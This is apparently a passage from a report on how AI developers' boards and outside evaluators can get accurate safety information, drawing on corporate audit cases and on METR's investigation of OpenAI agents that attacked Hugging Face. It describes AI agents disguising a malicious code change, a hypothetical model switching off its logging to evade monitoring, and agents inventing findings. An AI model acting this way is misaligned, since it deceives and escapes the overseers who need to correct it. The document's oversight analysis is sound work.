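In 2024 Anthropic chose Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Colleagues cannot easily ignore a co-founder, and Kaplan understands the models. But he also helps build the models whose risks he judges, an arrangement that a bank supervisor would probably question.

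OpenAI's experience shows how easily a company can move a risk officer. It removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its preparedness team in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI announced neither change publicly. Mądry reportedly moved to work on AI reasoning. Candela described his move as a return to hands-on work, and OpenAI said it had consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. These may have been ordinary career moves, but if they had required board approval, directors would at least have had an occasion to ask about the reasons for them.

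### Private meetings between directors and staff

The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet separately with management, internal auditors and outside auditors from time to time. A board safety committee could hold similar meetings with evaluators. A fixed schedule protects the people who attend, because they don't have to reveal that something is wrong by asking to see a director.

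It also matters who picks the employee. Suppose the invented company's safety group has eight members, including the two who wanted to delay. An executive could always send one of the other six. If directors drew two names at random, they would meet at least one dissenter 46% of the time (1 − 15/28), and if they drew four, 79% of the time. They could also meet all eight in an afternoon.

Staff at these meetings may not know what the board has already heard. An evaluator who assumes that directors have seen the 12% figure has no reason to mention it. Directors can give the evaluator the relevant part of the board paper and ask what is missing. Management may still be able to work out who prompted an awkward question, particularly when only two or three people worked on the test.

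### Confidential channels

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked the company to whom its whistleblower channels reported. If hotline reports go to the company's lawyers rather than the board, directors learn from them only what the lawyers pass on.

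Staff sometimes have no channel when they most need one. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that the investigation after Altman's dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, allowed staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer could go to a director. The officer was to update the board on substantial cases and overall trends, and presumably decided which cases were substantial. Even the quarterly reports to directors under California's SB 53 depend on staff being willing to report problems.

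Fear reduces the chance that a problem is reported proportionally more when few people know about it. Suppose ten people know, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If fear halves each person's chance, that figure falls by about a quarter, to 65%. With only two people, it falls by nearly half, from 36% to 19%. Many evaluation results are probably closer to the two-person case, since a handful of people run each test.

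### WorldCom's auditors and Wells Fargo's figures

WorldCom, an American telephone company, inflated its profits partly by recording as investments the fees it paid to use other networks. Its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found large entries that nobody could properly support. In June 2002 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper reported to Sullivan for most purposes, but she took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee.

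Her team kept tracing the entries and presented them to the committee on 20 June. Sullivan defended the accounting but didn't persuade the directors, and the company dismissed him. On 25 June it announced that it had wrongly recorded about $3.8 billion, of which $3.055 billion was from 2001 and $797 million from the first quarter of 2002.

Directors acted within about two weeks of Cooper's call, but the fraud was already years old. In its *Report of Investigation* (2003), a special committee of WorldCom's board found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002. The internal auditors had concentrated on how efficiently the company ran and left checking the accounts mostly to its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

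Wells Fargo had more elaborate controls. Employees of the bank's retail division, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, which the bank's independent directors published in April 2017, found that a May 2015 presentation to the board's risk committee mentioned 230 dismissals but omitted the division's total, which would have shown directors the scale of the problem. The board learned only from settlements with the authorities in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct. The two figures cover different dates, so the difference between them isn't necessarily the number of dismissals missing from the presentation.

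Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer, internal auditors, and legal and personnel departments. But the retail division's risk officer reported to the head of that division, and the central departments tended to defer to the division head. The personnel department had records of the misconduct but could not combine them. Auditors checked whether the bank's procedures for catching misconduct worked, and generally found that they did, but did not ask why there was so much misconduct. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was reassured that only about 1% of employees were fired for it, much as an executive might be reassured by "99.7% compliance".

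Cooper's reporting line was arguably worse than those at Wells Fargo, because she worked under the man whose accounts she was questioning. The difference therefore lay elsewhere. Her team could examine the entries directly, while Wells Fargo's directors relied on figures from the division under scrutiny. Cooper also had a specific sum that broke an accounting rule, and a director willing to act on it. At Wells Fargo, someone had to add up thousands of separate cases and recognise a pattern.

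Worrying evaluation results will often resemble the many individual sales abuses at Wells Fargo more than the accounting fraud at WorldCom. Executives can explain away one switched-off log or one run in which a model cheated, and there is no equivalent of an accounting standard to settle how many such incidents are too many. Safety auditors would therefore need permission to combine results across teams and investigate why problems recur, as well as direct access to a board member.

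### What studies of reporting lines have found

Researchers have studied internal audit for decades, mostly in relation to accounts and fraud. Schuett cites studies linking it to better financial performance and stronger controls, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors.

In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies. They found that internal audit improved financial reporting only when the auditors were both competent and independent of management. This suggests that even a fully independent auditor won't help an AI developer much if they can't interpret a safety evaluation transcript.

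*Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a case and reported either to management or to the audit committee. Those who reported to the committee felt more personally threatened by delivering a high rating, and they gave lower ratings than those who reported to management.

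Having auditors report directly to the board could therefore weaken the message this arrangement is meant to protect. The experiment used a hypothetical fraud case, and real auditors might behave differently when people could die. But a board can easily guard against the problem by asking to see the auditor's first rating and the reasons for any change.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

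*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account republished by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a news site reported on 1 September that Astra used a technique that made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

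All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They have described the reasons OpenAI gave them, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and the *Journal* report:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation. He says he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.
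- Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI gives a different account. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, research leaders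 said the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping model designs secret, and employers often have good reasons not to discuss dismissals publicly. But the three had also been pushing for commitments that could have constrained OpenAI's future designs, and management decided whether their conduct justified dismissal.

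Balesni says he discussed a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible with a board member and a senior executive. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' letter as saying that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They addressed the letter to board members and the Safety and Security Committee, among others. Neither side has said whether the committee reviewed the dismissals beforehand.

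A review by the committee could have helped both sides. Kolter and Christiano could have examined OpenAI's evidence in confidence and publicly confirmed it if it was strong, or intervened before the company lost three safety researchers if it was weak. A board could require such a review whenever management wants to dismiss someone who has recently investigated a safety incident or raised a concern with a director.

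Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang fears that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and no published survey shows how OpenAI's staff reacted. Still, some effect is likely whichever side is right, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is safe, and cautious people will probably avoid anything similar. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, which would reduce that uncertainty without revealing anything about the three cases.

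The case is weaker evidence about internal channels, because none of the three says that OpenAI dismissed them for speaking to a director. Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier dismissal is more relevant. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over alleged leaks. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Aschenbrenner says that this was a pretext and that OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

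On 29 October twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had left out the warnings the two employees gave before the Hugging Face attack. If so, Congress had much the same difficulty as a board that depends on management's account.

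### Would direct access do more harm than good?

Executives can fairly object that they can't run a company if a researcher who loses an argument can reopen it with a director the next day. Directors may give too much weight to a vivid complaint from someone who knows only some of the facts. Executives who feel bypassed may also volunteer less information to the board, as Adams and Ferreira's model of tough boards suggests.

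Boards can limit this by agreeing that directors will question staff but not instruct them. After a private meeting, directors can raise the issue with the responsible executive without naming anyone, and hear the executive's side before they act. Finance chiefs have long worked with auditors who meet directors privately, and most companies have remained manageable. The arrangement depends on directors who can tell a serious technical objection from a weak one, which is another reason to have people like Christiano on the committee.

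A harder worry to answer is that evaluators may write blander notes, or move the discussion to a phone call, if they expect directors and later perhaps a court to read what they write. The experiment with 172 auditors suggests that people soften a message when it goes higher. Fear that the wrong person will read a message can also affect the person raising the alarm, as when Sutskever sent his memo about Altman in a disappearing email.

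Much of the most important evidence exists whether or not anyone is willing to speak up. Computers record transcripts, logs and scores automatically, and staff can enter a test in the register before they know its result. An evaluator who writes "minor logging issue" doesn't change the record of the 24 runs in which the model switched logging off. Opinions and doubts are easier to lose, so directors should ask evaluators for them in person. They could also let evaluators approve the note of the conversation before management sees it.

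## Outside evaluators and access to raw data

Management can't dismiss an outside evaluator's staff, but it usually decides what they examine, which records they see and what they may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers typically share non-public information under individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. A developer can also substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication, so "independent access" can mean very different things.

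### Five powers that evaluators need

Suppose the invented company hires an outside evaluator to review the model that switched off logging in 24 of 200 server runs. The evaluator's report to directors will depend first on who chooses the questions. If the contract covers only whether the model helps people write malicious software, the evaluator could do excellent work without ever looking at the server evaluation, and directors would get an accurate, reassuring report that leaves out the disabled logging.

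An outside evaluator with access to the raw evaluation data can check management's answers. They could read the transcripts of the 31 flagged runs and decide for themselves whether the researcher was right to clear seven, rather than having to accept the official count of 24 from the score sheet.

Some questions need new tests. A transcript that stops at 100 commands doesn't show what the model would do with 1,000, and the three dropped evaluations left no transcripts. An evaluator who can run the model could also try ten other servers, which would show whether the 12% failure rate was specific to the first.

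Staff can tell an evaluator where to look. Someone might mention over lunch that three evaluations never ran, when the evaluator could have needed weeks to work that out from the files. Staff will be much more guarded if management chooses who may talk and sits in on the conversations.

An evaluator with all of these powers can still fail to inform the board. If the report goes to the executive responsible for the launch, directors may read only "External review complete, no blocking issues". A right to send directors the full report, without management's edits, would prevent that. But this right does little by itself, because management can still influence an unedited report by choosing which records the evaluator sees.

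Outside evaluators' right to publish is a partial substitute, since directors can read the published findings. However, public versions usually omit confidential details and may appear after the launch.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company:

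- **AAL-1** was the best current practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** takes both further, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
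- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. So even if a developer followed their advice, a determined executive might still deceive the auditors. A director who hears that a model has passed an independent audit should ask which level the audit reached.

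The paper also recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and a conclusion would expire when its assumptions stopped being true. Auditors could publish a redacted report and send the full version to executives and the board. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers accepted this advice.

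### What a random sample can find

No evaluator can read every transcript, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction p of a large set of transcripts shows a problem, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of transcripts with the problem | Chance that 300 random transcripts include at least one | Sample size needed for a 95% chance |
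|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.3% | 59% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |

In the invented company, 24 of the 8,000 runs (0.3%) went wrong. An evaluator who read 300 transcripts chosen at random from all the runs would have roughly a 40% chance of seeing none of the failures. If a staff member told the evaluator to look at the server evaluation, 25 random transcripts from it would include at least one failure about 96% of the time. At ten seconds a command, 25 full-length transcripts take about seven hours to read and 300 take 83, so the tip could save the evaluator two weeks of work.

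These probabilities apply only if the transcripts are chosen at random. An executive who supplied 300 runs from the other 39 evaluations would reduce the probability to zero. The sample can also be biased by accident. An engineer might export only runs with complete records, which would tend to exclude runs in which the model switched off logging. To avoid this, the evaluator should draw the sample from a list of every run, which a good test register would provide.

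The reader also has to recognise the problem. If 1% of transcripts show it but the reader notices it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one example in 300 transcripts falls from 95% to 78%. A transcript from the server evaluation ends with a successful repair and a report of success. A director who didn't know what the disabled program was for could read the whole transcript and see nothing wrong.

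Directors also need help interpreting the sample. One bad transcript in 300 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Even with no bad transcripts, the rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks. Most directors would need an adviser who understands models and doesn't work for management.

### Six days after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their working conditions in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises in late July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

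On their first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. They significantly expanded and revised their report after each return visit. A board that received their findings on 31 July, when the investigation was supposed to end, would have had a noticeably poorer account.

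To check how complete the second set was, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the run that each came from. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and neither set of transcripts was a random sample of all their runs. The investigation therefore describes how the agents that took part behaved, but does not give a rate of misbehaviour for OpenAI's agents in general.

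The researchers had some of the five powers, with limits on each:

- They answered seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had defined. The effectiveness of the safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were all out of scope.
- They could read transcripts with the models' reasoning included, but they had to ask OpenAI for data and couldn't search its systems themselves.
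- They could run experiments, but not on the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

A board deciding whether to restart testing would particularly want to know whether the safeguards worked and whether the fixes would last. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full outside investigation should trace the root causes and assess the developer's planned countermeasures, which METR admits could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to establish a reliable outline of what had happened, but probably not much more.

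Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious software change as an innocuous one, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

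GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but admitted that it might have missed one. METR thinks the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI agents. Still, directors who get such a report should ask which conclusions a person checked against the transcripts.

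### From visits to desks

Developers had been giving outside evaluators more access for several years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models to test by their own methods. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff for a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its models, data or staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

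OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review part of its internal systems, according to the broadcaster CNA. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Directors who hear that a problem has been fixed after an outside review should ask whether the evaluator has checked the fix or only management has.

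Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broader. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams.

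Anthropic's employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. No other public arrangement comes as close to free conversation with staff.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest tier. Calling both METR and SecureBio "independent evaluators"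 in a board paper would be accurate but would obscure a large difference in what they can see and publish.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on a separate subject. The evaluators can use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers have, including source code, training data and saved versions of models from different points in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

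Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

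Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend. It hopes to follow this with eight weeks of work in early 2027, with access to information on how test results affect release decisions. The second project would come closest to showing how information reaches the people who make those decisions, though it isn't clear whether it would cover the board.

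Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because the main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

Critics complained that none of this matched Altman's promise of "employee-like access". The most detailed objections came from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before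 having a substantive conversation with them.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled asking colleagues why outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more. According to thezvi, nobody had a good answer, and all three researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. He adds that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

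OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

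The critics seem right about the promise, since an employee who couldn't use Slack or choose whom to talk to would find the job very difficult. But narrow access can produce useful findings if it covers the right subject. If the trouble is in OpenAI's largest training run, METR's freedom to choose what to look for there could be more informative for directors than a month of reading Slack.

The approved list is a particular concern for directors because it lets management influence which staff an evaluator hears from. If the person who objected to clearing seven server runs isn't on the list, Apollo might never learn about the dispute. The committee could ask OpenAI for the list and for every request to speak to anyone not on it, including how long management took to answer.

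### Who gets the full report

| Arrangement | Who gets the full version | What the public gets | Who decides on redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | A long report with some redactions | OpenAI, but METR could state whether they affected its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's pilot | OpenAI, which received 61 pages | A broad summary | OpenAI, and the evaluators could not independently disclose them |
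| METR's 11-week study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic | Anthropic | A report with many redactions | Anthropic |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Not stated | METR's risk assessments | Anthropic, within narrow categories set in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Not stated | Two reports from Apollo and some findings from Goodfire. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

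Where the table names a company as the recipient, the report could have gone to an engineer, an executive or the whole board. None of the published terms appears to give an evaluator the right to report findings directly to directors. OpenAI cited the White House Accord when it announced its November agreements, so its board committee may receive Apollo's report, but the Accord doesn't guarantee the committee an unedited copy.

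The terms also do not name an independent person to settle disputes over redactions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developer approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also gives management a say in which staff concerns Apollo can publish as evidence. Directors could ask Apollo for the original information whenever OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

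In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI allowed METR to publish at most thirty direct quotations of the models' reasoning, while METR's private report contained over a hundred. The private report would be more useful to a director who wanted to check METR's interpretation of the models' motives.

Anthropic's risk report shows how much the wording of a summary can matter. The public version, released in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. It is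 not known which version Anthropic's directors read.

METR's 11-week study examined the same question. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* notes that Anthropic shared more information than it had first agreed to, then seemed to make liberal use of its right to redact. A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in November. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to share the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

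This is a reasonable argument for keeping some material from the public and perhaps from members of Parliament. It doesn't justify keeping that material from a developer's own directors, who owe the company a duty of confidentiality and oversee its most sensitive decisions. The board safety committee could also settle disputes about redactions, because its members can see the material that management wants to remove.

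### Monitoring boards in drug trials

Medical researchers have a more established way to keep a company away from results it has a stake in. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the company sponsoring the trial don't know who is taking the new drug. An independent data and safety monitoring board can see each group's results while the trial is running, and it can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing much worse.

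Pfizer relied on such a board when it tested torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease by raising "good" cholesterol. About 15,000 patients took an existing cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. Torcetrapib raised good cholesterol by about 72% within a year. On 2 December 2006 the monitoring board told Pfizer that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug.

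Until then, a Pfizer executive looking at the combined figures would have seen 133 deaths, or just under 1% of patients who were already at high risk. The combined figure hid the danger, much as the 99.7% hid the server failures, and only comparing the groups revealed it. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter and colleagues, 2007) reported the final counts, which had risen to 93 and 59.

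An AI developer could copy parts of this by having an outside evaluator receive the results of the most important tests when management does and send them to the board safety committee under a rule directors had already approved. Management would then have no chance to decide whether a bad result was worth mentioning.

But the comparison with drug trials fails in several ways:

- Anyone can count deaths. Whether a model "evaded monitoring" when it switched the logging back on at the end is a matter of judgement, so two honest evaluators may count differently.
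- A trial randomly assigns patients to groups, which makes it easier to attribute extra deaths to the drug. A test of one model has no such control group.
- Pfizer didn't need to know which patients had died on torcetrapib in order to run the trial. AI engineers need transcripts to find faults and repair them, so keeping results from them for months would make the model less safe.
- Trials usually run for years, while developers may have only weeks between a test and a launch.
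- A company can't sell a new drug without a regulator's approval, so it has little to gain by ignoring the monitoring board. Most AI developers can still release a model after a bad outside report.

A drug trial's monitoring board also reports to the sponsor, which normally appoints and pays its members. Independence therefore doesn't always require outside funding. It depends more on everyone accepting the rules before the results arrive and on the sponsor being unable to see the results first.

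### Secrecy, cost and dependence

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Shortly before Anthropic announced its agreement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably worry that a future attack would expose transcripts from unreleased models.

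OpenAI's precautions in the pilot, with company devices that stayed on site, are a sensible response to that risk. But they don't justify keeping the 61 pages from directors, and evaluators can report their findings while protecting most secrets. For example, a director needs to know that a model switched off its logging in 12% of server runs, but not which commands it used.

Deep access is expensive. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days. Few researchers could have paid for the same analysis themselves. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so at least one evaluator can pay its staff without depending on the companies it assesses.

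METR still depends on developers for access. In its Hugging Face report, METR said that its work relies on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR felt this pressure without being paid by the developer, and payment would presumably increase it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

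NDTV notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts. A board could reduce the pressure on evaluators without involving a government by having its safety committee choose the evaluator and approve any early end to the contract. An evaluator with a two-year contract that management can't cancel has less to fear from writing an unwelcome report. The committee would have to avoid simply accepting management's recommendation.

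Too much access can also overwhelm evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, which follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to leave some important material unread. They could use AI agents to read more, but this would introduce the errors that METR described.

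Directors have even less time, so they too would need a summary of a 61-page report. The evaluator should write it, with the full text attached, and include a list of what they asked for and didn't get. In the invented company, that list might read:

> We asked for the three evaluations that staff planned but did not run. Management told us they were out of scope. We asked to speak to the two members of the safety group who had wanted to delay the launch, and spoke to one.
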